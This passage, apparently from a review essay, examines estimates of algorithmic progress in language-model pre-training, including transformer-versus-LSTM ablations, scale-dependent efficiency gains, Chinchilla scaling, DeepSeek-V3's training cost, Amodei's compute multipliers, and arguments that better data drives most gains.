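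Capabilities also spread when a developer releases a finished model, since nobody else has to repeat the training. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. For policy, it concludes that whatever the leading models can do will probably be widely available, without restrictions, within about a year.

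None of this shows how soon the leading models will reach a new capability, and Scher says his estimate is not about the frontier. The catch-up line is the same whether the new methods work equally well in the largest runs or mostly help small models copy what large ones can already do.

The Rosetta Stone figures allow a rough check on whether Scher's rates could also hold at the frontier. On that scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, and the best models improved by 0.69 units a year after April 2024. An efficiency gain of 60× a year at the frontier would account for all 0.69 units, which is hard to believe because compute was growing too. A gain of 16× together with 5× more compute would give 0.74 units, close to the observed improvement. The check depends on the 0.39 figure, which comes from twelve Llama models.

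Fast catch-up could still affect the frontier indirectly. If a company's best model will have cheap rivals within a year, the company can't rely on income from it for long and has more reason to spend on the next one.

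## Experiments that remove or rescale individual improvements

Whitfill's remedy for the bias in published models was to run experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues did this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade, to see how much of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 they could reproduce. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for what they had not tested.

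### Taking improvements out one at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. Gundlach and colleagues started from a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped in older components one by one. For each variant, they retuned the learning rate and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

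| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters during training | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
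| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older ones | under 1.05× |

Forecasters usually multiply the gains from individual improvements together. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that combined four older components and resembled the original 2017 design. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for. If so, replacing modern components one at a time exaggerates how much each contributed.

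The size of that shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted through many training runs. For a comparison of individual runs, a footnote in the revised paper gives 2.7×, which is much closer to 3.55×.

The team took estimates for three other sources of progress from the literature instead of testing them. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.7× for better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and up to 3× for better data. Multiplied together, they come to roughly 10×.

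### Where the transformer pulls ahead

Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer instead processes each token using direct access to all the tokens before it. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and tuned the learning rates the same way for both.

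In the first version of the paper, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at the easier of two loss levels and 26 times as efficient at the harder one. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, places these points at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the gap quadrupled while compute rose 30-fold. But as compute grew, the modern and Retro transformers improved at almost the same rate as each other, and so did transformers trained with Adam (a close relative of AdamW) and with SGD.

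A growing gap follows from a small difference in exponents. Take away the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that the rest falls as C^(−a) for the transformer and as C^(−b) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so

compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(a/b − 1)

If a and b are equal, the gain is constant. The paper reports an exponent of 0.094 for its transformers. If b were 0.070, an illustrative value, the gain would grow as C^0.34, and each tenfold increase in compute would multiply it by 2.2.

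Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two that found little difference between architectures and one on speech that found transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs, as in their own experiments.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent improvement is a change in the ratio of training text to model size. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Later researchers traced the Kaplan team's error to the small models it used, the parameters it left out of its count, and a fixed warm-up period at the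 start of training.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla rule, the same compute should have been used to train a model less than a third as large, with about 51 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla law is true, worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and found how much less compute the Chinchilla rule needs for the same loss. The two rules nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan studied but diverge at larger ones. The gain is 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and nearly 10× at around 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

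This is how much developers would have gained if they had followed Kaplan's rule exactly until they switched. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows what rule many of them used.

### One invention that looks like many

Suppose researchers invent a method that improves efficiency 10× at the training compute then in use, and invent nothing more for eight years. The method's advantage grows as C^0.34, where C is training compute, and C grows 4.2× a year, the trend the first version of the paper uses.

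| Years since the invention | Training compute | Gain over the old method at current compute | Gain at the original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 10× |
| 2 | 18 | 27× | 10× |
| 4 | 310 | 71× | 10× |
| 6 | 5,500 | 190× | 10× |
| 8 | 97,000 | 500× | 10× |

Comparing each year's new model with the old method makes efficiency appear to grow by 63% a year, as if laboratories were steadily making discoveries. But when models are trained at the original size, efficiency jumps once and then stays flat.

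Gundlach and colleagues also get 63% when they compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same series shows a constant gain of 2×. Someone could therefore measure exponential progress over the LSTM for decades even if no new model were more efficient than its predecessor. A rate of algorithmic progress means little unless its author names the old method and the amount of compute.

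Forethought applies this to the paper's totals. Efficiency relative to the LSTM rises 21,400-fold by 2025 along the actual trend in compute, but only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 to get the doubling times of about 7 and 13 months mentioned at the start.

Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. In the first version, the improvements that don't depend on scale account for only about 2.6×, which over eight years is one doubling every 70 months.

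If this is right, a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than its designers expect. Forethought gives the example of a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also restrict research, partly because its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, as it may have, the cap would be more effective by itself and the case for restricting research would be weaker. But Forethought also expects that plans to keep raising compute while holding algorithms back would work badly. Scale-dependent improvements become more obvious as runs grow, and even a clumsy version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

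Small developers have gained much less from the same inventions. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the paper's first version puts algorithmic progress at only 20×, less than its estimate of 32× for ten years of Moore's law. That 20× can't be right if it is meant to include the transformer, because the experiments had already shown a gap of 26× with about a thirtieth of the compute. Forethought's estimate of 155× fits better. It is also close to the total of about 153× implied by the rate Gundlach later gave for models of this size, 1.58× a year between 2012 and 2023.

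### Which total belongs to which year

People cite several totals from this work. The first version of the paper gives a gain of 6,930× by 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and 21,400× by 2025, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Both compare the same methods with an LSTM, so the threefold difference comes entirely from extending the compute trend by two years.

A revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* from autumn 2026 lowers the 2023 total to 3,360×, but the paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930×.

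| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, easier loss level | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer over LSTM, harder loss level | 26× | 29× |
| The same gap, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule, 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, 2023 compute | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
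| Average yearly gain | 2.23× | 2.1× |

Ho cites the first version's rate as "2.23× per year" and correctly treats it as a factor. Compounded over eleven years, a factor of 2.23 gives about 6,800×, close to the stated total. If the rate meant growth of 223% a year, the annual factor would be 3.23 and the total would be around 400,000×. But Ho applies the rate to runs of 10²³ FLOP, while the paper derives it for 2012 to 2023, and so for runs nearly ten times smaller.

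The choice of period also affects Forethought's doubling times. Forethought notes that 7 months is very close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, but their estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and Forethought starts the clock in 2017. Counted from 2012, the doubling times are longer:

| | Total gain by 2025 | Doubling time from 2017 | Doubling time from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute on its trend | 21,400× | 7 months | 11 months |
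| Compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 13 months | 21 months |

The near-match with 8 months is therefore mostly a coincidence of the starting date. The more useful result is that holding compute fixed roughly doubles the time in either case.

MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, wrote on the EA Forum that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of the gains by 2025. That percentage is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The two improvements multiply to about 8,500×, and everything else adds a further factor of 2.5.

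The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. It leaves out tokenizers and data because estimates of their effects are so uncertain. Adding tokenizers at 1.7× and data at 3× would bring the total to about 17,000×, leaving no large gap to explain if the extrapolation holds.

### Five or six orders of magnitude

Most of the total comes from scales larger than any the team trained at. The first version's runs reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so an estimate at 10²³ FLOP extends the transformer trend by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM trend by more than six. Ho calls this extrapolating "heroically". He likes the general idea, partly because researchers have long had signs that some architectures scale better than others, but he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper.

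The exponents show how fragile the result is. Start from a gap of 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and extend it to 10²³, using 0.094 for the transformer:

| LSTM exponent | Growth of the gap | Gap at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | C^0.45 | 21,000× |
| 0.070 | C^0.34 | 4,500× |
| 0.075 | C^0.25 | 1,200× |

The paper's own revision is an example of this. Both measured gaps rose slightly, but the ratio of the second to the first fell from 4.1 to 3.7. The extrapolated gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan transformer fell by half.

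Better tuning could change the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they learned only by experiment that turning off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising small datasets, cut one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They accept that untried settings might shrink the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change how it grows. SGD, for example, long looked far worse than Adam for training transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. However, their transformer exponent agrees with those of other careful studies, and the revised version of their paper reports that the two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the efficiency gains across the assumptions it tested.

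The compute trend also follows notable models in general, so it runs well below the largest ones. It reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, while GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. At GPT-4's scale, the same formula would make the gap over the LSTM roughly twelve times larger. Ho says the 2.23× figure might rise with higher compute or a broader set of innovations. The current figure is far below his guess of 10× a year, though he thinks the two numbers measure somewhat different things.

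Ho also objects that the team tested few innovations, ran no experiments on data, did not study post-training, and analysed a period that ends in 2023, before reasoning models. He points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods need growing compute to yield more, so they don't explain that improvement well. He thinks improved data is a better explanation.

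Gundlach and colleagues concede most of these points and claim less than some readers have attributed to them. Their claim covers only pre-training, and their study period excludes the changes brought by reasoning models. They defend their small runs by noting that the papers that introduced many of these improvements used models only slightly larger. They did not rescale every component separately, but removing the four newer components together barely changed the transformer's exponent. They also count only FLOP, so they miss improvements that make training more stable or reduce the hours it takes. Ho, who spoke to Gundlach, says the project was short of compute and that someone should give the team more.

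It is still unclear whether post-training gains depend on scale. Ho cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that changes to reinforcement-learning methods altered the slope of training curves. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably fails below some scale, because a developer can't reward successes that a weak model never produces. Forethought knows of no experiment that measures post-training gains as a function of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues do for pre-training.

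### Mixture-of-experts gains may also grow

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have many more parameters than an ordinary "dense" model without using more compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues give this design a constant gain of 2×. Forethought argues that the gain is larger and depends on scale. It cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which reports a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which reports 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the gain over a dense model grows with compute.

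The two studies report different gains because the higher figure comes from a hundredth of the compute used in the other study. Using the lower figure instead of 2× would raise the revised 2023 total from 3,360× to about 12,000× and increase the share that depends on scale.

A LessWrong commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also thought 2× was too low for the gain from mixture-of-experts models, but for a different reason. The commenter found gains in a January 2025 paper of about 3× for models that use one-eighth of their experts at a time and 6× for those that use one thirty-second. These models need three and six times as much text per active parameter, respectively, to perform best, so researchers who train a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one on the same amount of text will underestimate the gain. This evidence shows that the gain rises as models use a smaller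 fraction of their experts, not that it rises with compute.

The revised paper keeps the 2× estimate, citing several controlled comparisons that found gains at or below it. It acknowledges that newer ways of increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but says they fall outside the period it covers. This is a fair defence of the historical total, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to apply the paper's short list of scale-dependent improvements to models built after 2023.

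### Sorting improvements by the compute they need

Six months before the MIT paper, a group at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion with a looser method. Henry Josephson described the work in a guest post for Epoch AI. The group followed four families of models (GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek) from about 2017 and noted which improvements appeared at every size and which appeared only in the largest models. It called an improvement compute-independent if it helps small models and continues to help larger ones, and compute-dependent if it has little benefit or even does harm until compute is high.

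The group then tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate the same attention step), which it classed as compute-independent, gave a combined gain of 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which it classed as compute-dependent, gave no gain in training. The group relied on published estimates for the transformer's gain, which were 10× to 50× at large scale. Josephson concluded that compute-dependent advances had supplied perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

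The 99% figure depends almost entirely on XLab's classification of the transformer as compute-dependent, since nearly every compute-dependent advance it found was the transformer or a derivative. The MIT experiments cast doubt on that classification. In those experiments, the transformer was already six to eight times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, far less compute than any serious model uses. XLab's definition counts an advance as compute-independent if it helps small models, even if it helps large ones more, whereas the MIT group would class the same advance as scale-dependent. XLab also tested its improvements at only one model size, so its classification rests mainly on which models happened to use them.

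The difference affects who can find an improvement. Only a laboratory with a great deal of compute can discover one that is useless at small scale, but a small team can notice one that is already worth 6× in a tiny model and measure how the advantage grows. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised a related objection to Josephson, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed as frontier-sized runs became rarer. Josephson answered that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many effects that outsiders would miss.

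He offers DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress under a shortage of chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But he believes the methods that helped DeepSeek most, such as its mixture-of-experts design, work best at scale. Although export controls on chips had limited the company's choices, it still had enough compute to use these methods.

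### Gains that fade

An improvement can also stop helping after a few years, when models are larger or the tests have changed. Multiplying every year's gain together then overstates how much today's best models benefit from past research. The LessWrong commenter who compared progress to a farm growing more apples one year and more oranges the next made this point. The commenter's main example was the preparation of training text, where strict selection helps a small model but leaves a larger one with too little text.

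For gains that do last, the commenter preferred direct comparisons, in which researchers train old and new designs on the same data. One such comparison, in the paper that introduced the rival Mamba architecture, suggests that six years of changes to the dense transformer improved its efficiency by about 5× in total, or 1.3× a year, far below the 3× or more that forecasters often use. The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts designs and better data, but its result is consistent with the MIT ablations, which also suggest that small changes to the transformer have added up to little.

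Another commenter replied that most well-known improvements still help at larger scales, including the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. They also cited comparisons in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper in which efficiency had improved by around 4× a year, as evidence that gains can compound for at least three years. The first commenter answered that a small new model matching a large old one isn't conclusive, because an improvement's value at the frontier depends on whether the largest models still use it and whether it helps with the tasks people now care about.

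The experiments give mixed evidence on whether efficiency gains carry over to larger models. Within the range the MIT group tested, the combined benefit of the post-2017 changes neither shrank nor grew, so at least those gains seem to carry over. For data, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a forecaster who measures the benefit of filtering on small models and multiplies it into an estimate for the frontier would be counting a gain that the largest models don't get.

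## What laboratory leaders say, and attempts to itemise the gains

Researchers outside the leading companies can test only published methods. People inside the companies know about the others, but they seldom quantify the gains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did so in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he guessed that efficiency was improving about 4× a year.

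### Compute multipliers

Amodei's "compute multiplier" is much like a compute-equivalent gain but is measured in money, so a 2× multiplier halves the cost of training a model to a given standard. He writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and once in a while finds one of about 10×.

He starts from a rate of 1.68× a year, from a paper his team published in 2020. He almost certainly means Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which found a 16-month halving time, equivalent to 1.68× a year. He thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and he notes that the rate leaves out hardware and how efficiently companies use it. He gives no calculation for the 4×.

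It isn't clear whether Amodei's 4× includes cheaper hardware. He counts better model designs and more efficient ways of running a model on the same chips, and he says new generations of hardware have the same effect. If the figure does include hardware, a forecaster has to remove that part before comparing it with estimates of software progress. Dividing by Epoch AI's figures for hardware improvement, 1.35× to 1.49× a year, would leave 2.7× to 3×, about the same as the much-cited rate for pre-training.

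### The $5.6 million training run

Amodei was responding to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. After R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips.

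Much of the surprise came from comparing the cost of one training run with the whole budgets of American companies. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to a US House committee that DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments. DeepSeek's own paper also said this, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Amodei cites reports, which he can't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He puts the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, so it cost at most about ten times as much as DeepSeek's final run.

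The reported hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size trained on that much text. This is a check on the chip-hours, but it doesn't explain why the model was so good.

Specialists had noticed V3 a month before the stock market reacted. Soon after the model's release, Willison compared its training time with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *DeepSeek v3*. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable developer, and that people were "way overreacting".

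Amodei argues that V3 was "on-trend at best". If training costs fall 4× a year, he reasons, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become 3 to 4 times cheaper to train by January 2025. He judges V3 to be worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would be normal. But elsewhere in the essay he says the models are 7 to 10 months apart, which would make the expected saving 2.2× to 3.2×, or 4.5× to 6.3× after his adjustment for quality. If the "few" tens of millions of dollars he gives as Sonnet's training cost means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost 3.6 to 9 times less. By his numbers, then, V3 was close to the trend, possibly a little ahead of it. Outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost or the adjustment for quality.

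Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B instead. V3 did at least as well with about a tenth of the compute, which the newsletter called impressive but not highly unusual when efficiency improves about 3× a year. The gap is more unusual than that suggests, because the two models came out five months apart, and a 3× yearly rate saves only a factor of 1.6 in that time. Even Scher's 16× yearly rate would save only a factor of 3.2. Either V3 was far ahead of the trend or, more likely, Llama was an inefficient model to start from, as Shah had argued about the catch-up estimates.

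Amodei and Epoch AI argued that companies would use the savings from cheaper training to train better models, as they had done before. Epoch AI noted that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while efficiency was improving. It also expected DeepSeek-V3's main innovations to help in the largest runs, whereas distillation mostly helps others catch up.

### Byrnes's list

Steven Byrnes tried to check claims like Amodei's by adding up the improvements that outsiders know about. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026, he sorts them into five groups. He says he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

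| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Mixture-of-experts designs, better rules for adjusting parameters | Under 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla rule |
| Long-context methods | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Hardware-specific optimisation | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic, dividing work among chips | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version on the same hardware |
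| Data | Expert-written examples, synthetic text, filtering | Important, but no figure |
| Changes that are not efficiency gains | Learning from human feedback, reasoning, images, use of tools | None |

He gets a rough figure for learning algorithms by multiplying estimates of 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for tricks they left out. The result is about 9×, or roughly 30% a year since 2018.

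Gains from long-context methods are harder to express as a factor of compute saved, because the old method could not practically do the same task. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short one it needed so much memory that the chips would have sat mostly idle. In 2019, multi-query attention reduced the memory needed, with some loss of quality that later versions mostly recovered. Another method, YaRN, adapts a model trained mainly on short texts to long ones with little further training.

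Byrnes compares this list with a total gain of at least 3,000×, which he thinks Amodei's essay implies for the roughly seven years Amodei had worked on transformers. Three of the "once in a while" 10× multipliers alone would multiply to 1,000×. Learning algorithms supply less than 10×, and Byrnes doubts that long-context methods supply 100×. Gains from optimisation can't keep growing exponentially either, because no chip can run above 100% of its peak speed and no number can take up less than one bit.

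### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware growth as algorithmic progress. He imagines that Anthropic uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips. The larger network is harder to coordinate, so utilisation falls to 40% until engineers find a way to restore it. Suppose the company had doubled its chips:

| | Chips | Utilisation | Useful compute |
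|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After the purchase | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| After the engineers' work | 200 | 60% | 120 |

To people inside the company, the engineers' work looks like a 1.5× multiplier because it raised useful compute from 80 to 120. Outside observers see twice the chips at the same utilisation, so the company's compute has doubled. A forecaster who multiplies that 2× growth by the engineers' 1.5× gets 3×, although useful compute only doubled.

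The same thing can happen when a new chip handles lower-precision numbers faster. Engineers may have to rework the training method to use the lower precision, and could fairly call the result a 1.3× multiplier. But anyone who tracks chip performance per dollar has already counted that gain.

Byrnes offers this as his best guess at what Amodei means, and is still confused by the passage. The charge applies more clearly to forecasters than to Amodei, whose essay uses the 4× to predict how fast the cost of training falls, and such a prediction should include hardware and optimisation. Forecasters make the error when they treat his 4× as a rate of software progress and multiply it by the growth in compute.

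### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters answered that Amodei had guessed the rate for 2025, not the average over seven years. Byrnes replied that progress was unlikely to be much faster now than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. One commenter thought the growing number of researchers might outweigh the shortage of easy improvements.

Amodei's wording supports the commenters, because he gives a rate of 1.68× a year for 2020 and says it has probably risen significantly. If the rate stayed at 1.68× from 2018 to 2020 and then climbed steadily to 4× by 2025, the total gain would be about 330×, roughly a tenth of Byrnes's minimum. The three 10× multipliers also may not combine to 1,000×, since the improvements in the MIT experiments saved less when combined than their separate gains implied.

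Another commenter objected that Byrnes's list was too short, and named fifteen methods from DeepSeek's and Kimi's papers that the MIT group had not tested. They include training a model to predict several tokens at once, having a language model rephrase the training text, and using a variant of Muon, which the commenter estimated at about 2× by itself. One of the MIT authors replied that they had deliberately stopped their study at mid-2023. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to 10×. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but estimated the compute needed to develop each one, not how much compute it saved, so the number of innovations doesn't show how large the total gain was.

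The same commenter thought Byrnes had overestimated optimisation, and listed the utilisation that developers had reported for large training runs:

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | One V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

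The commenter drafted most of this with an AI model and then corrected it, so a forecaster should check the figures against the original papers before relying on them. If the figures are right, the highest utilisation is less than twice the lowest, and there is no steady rise. Optimisation would then explain very little of the yearly gain in efficiency. The figures fit Byrnes's example, because engineers have had to work hard to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grew. They leave out the gain from lower-precision arithmetic, which raises the peak speed itself.

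A commenter also objected to Byrnes's last group, arguing that the benefit of reinforcement learning can be expressed as a saving in compute, because it lets a small model match a larger one that has had only pre-training. This is a fair criticism of the classification, but it doesn't help explain the 4×. Amodei treats reinforcement learning separately, as a new kind of scaling, and the commenter agreed that Amodei had left it out of the multipliers.

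### The case for data

The commenter who listed the DeepSeek methods also gave an example of a large gain that no known algorithm explains. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 matched two open model families from 2023 while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suggested that the training text could be the reason, since DeepMind had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the collection used to train the other two families. He accepted that better-tuned settings or secret methods could also explain the gain.

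Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of the recent gains. His main example is Qwen3, which he says has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on more text, much of which closely matches the tasks that developers test, such as mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to parents preparing a child for one exam from birth.

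He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI companies. These companies pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy copies of websites for models to practise on. Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data.

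The companies' spending on data shows that they value it, but doesn't measure how much compute it saves. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and thinks new algorithms have begun to matter more since 2024. The LessWrong user who reposted his essay as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* had to correct a claim about how a paper's results bore on the question. The MIT experiments are weak evidence either way, because they measure loss on a fixed collection of text. Better training data may greatly improve a model's exam scores while barely changing its loss on that text.

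Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and said he would bet that data mattered more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small version of that experiment. The experiment pairs seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scores the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the progress.

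The article describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiplied as savings in compute, 12× and 3.7× would combine to 44×. But the 2025 recipe with 2025 data improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years. The gains may be roughly additive in benchmark points, but they don't multiply as savings in compute.

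Millidge would have won his bet at this scale, but the experiment doesn't test his whole argument, because its data collections are mostly selected from the same web pages and include no expert-written or synthetic data. The article also warns that careful filtering helps small models most, and that many changes to model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Both points suggest that the share of gains due to data could be smaller for frontier models.

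### What the lists leave unexplained

The factors that people have itemised come nowhere near the million-fold gain that Ho's 10× a year implies between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Learning algorithms beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla rule | 10× |
| The Chinchilla rule | 3.7× to 10× |
| Better public training text | 12× |
| Product | 440× to 1,200× |

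Spread over the almost six years between the two models, the product is about 3× a year. This roughly matches the usual pre-training estimate, though the figures come from different scales and multiplying them probably overstates the total. Even so, the itemised gains are plausible sources for a rate of 3× a year, whereas a rate of 10× would leave a factor of about a thousand unexplained.

Synthetic data and distillation could explain some of the gap, but Ho notes that several studies tried to exclude models that relied on them and still found very fast progress. Post-training could also explain some of it. Anthropic's safety policy estimates that post-training contributes 3× a year, which would nearly close the gap over six years, but the company calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning. Ho doesn't think Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously.

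The million-fold figure may also hold only for benchmarks. If GPT-2's training text contained hardly any worked mathematics, a model trained on more of the same kind of text might need an enormous amount of compute to pass a mathematics exam. Adding worked examples would then count as a huge saving in compute, although it may do little for the model's other abilities.

### What insiders can establish

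Amodei's essay is good evidence that companies keep finding improvements they don't publish, and that the public lists are therefore incomplete. It is much weaker evidence for a rate of 4×. He doesn't specify an old method, a test or an amount of compute, so nobody can reproduce the number. He also refers readers to another estimate, so his guess may not be independent of the published ones.

Amodei and DeepSeek's chief executive both gave accounts that suited their own interests. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls on chips, and a fast underlying trend makes DeepSeek's achievement look more ordinary. He wrote that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), had said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips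 were.

Claims about a released model are easier to check. DeepSeek published the V3 model, so anyone can confirm its size, though Amodei notes that outsiders can't confirm how much text it trained on. Statements about large experiments can also be informative even if they don't give a yearly rate. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", which few outsiders could afford to find out for themselves.

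A company could answer much of the question by reporting how much compute its 2022 and 2025 training recipes each need to reach the same score. Ho acknowledges that some researchers inside the companies may already know the answer.

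## Reasoning models and the shift of compute to later stages

Most of the estimates so far describe pre-training, but developers have since moved much of their effort to the later stages. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out a "chain of thought" before answering.

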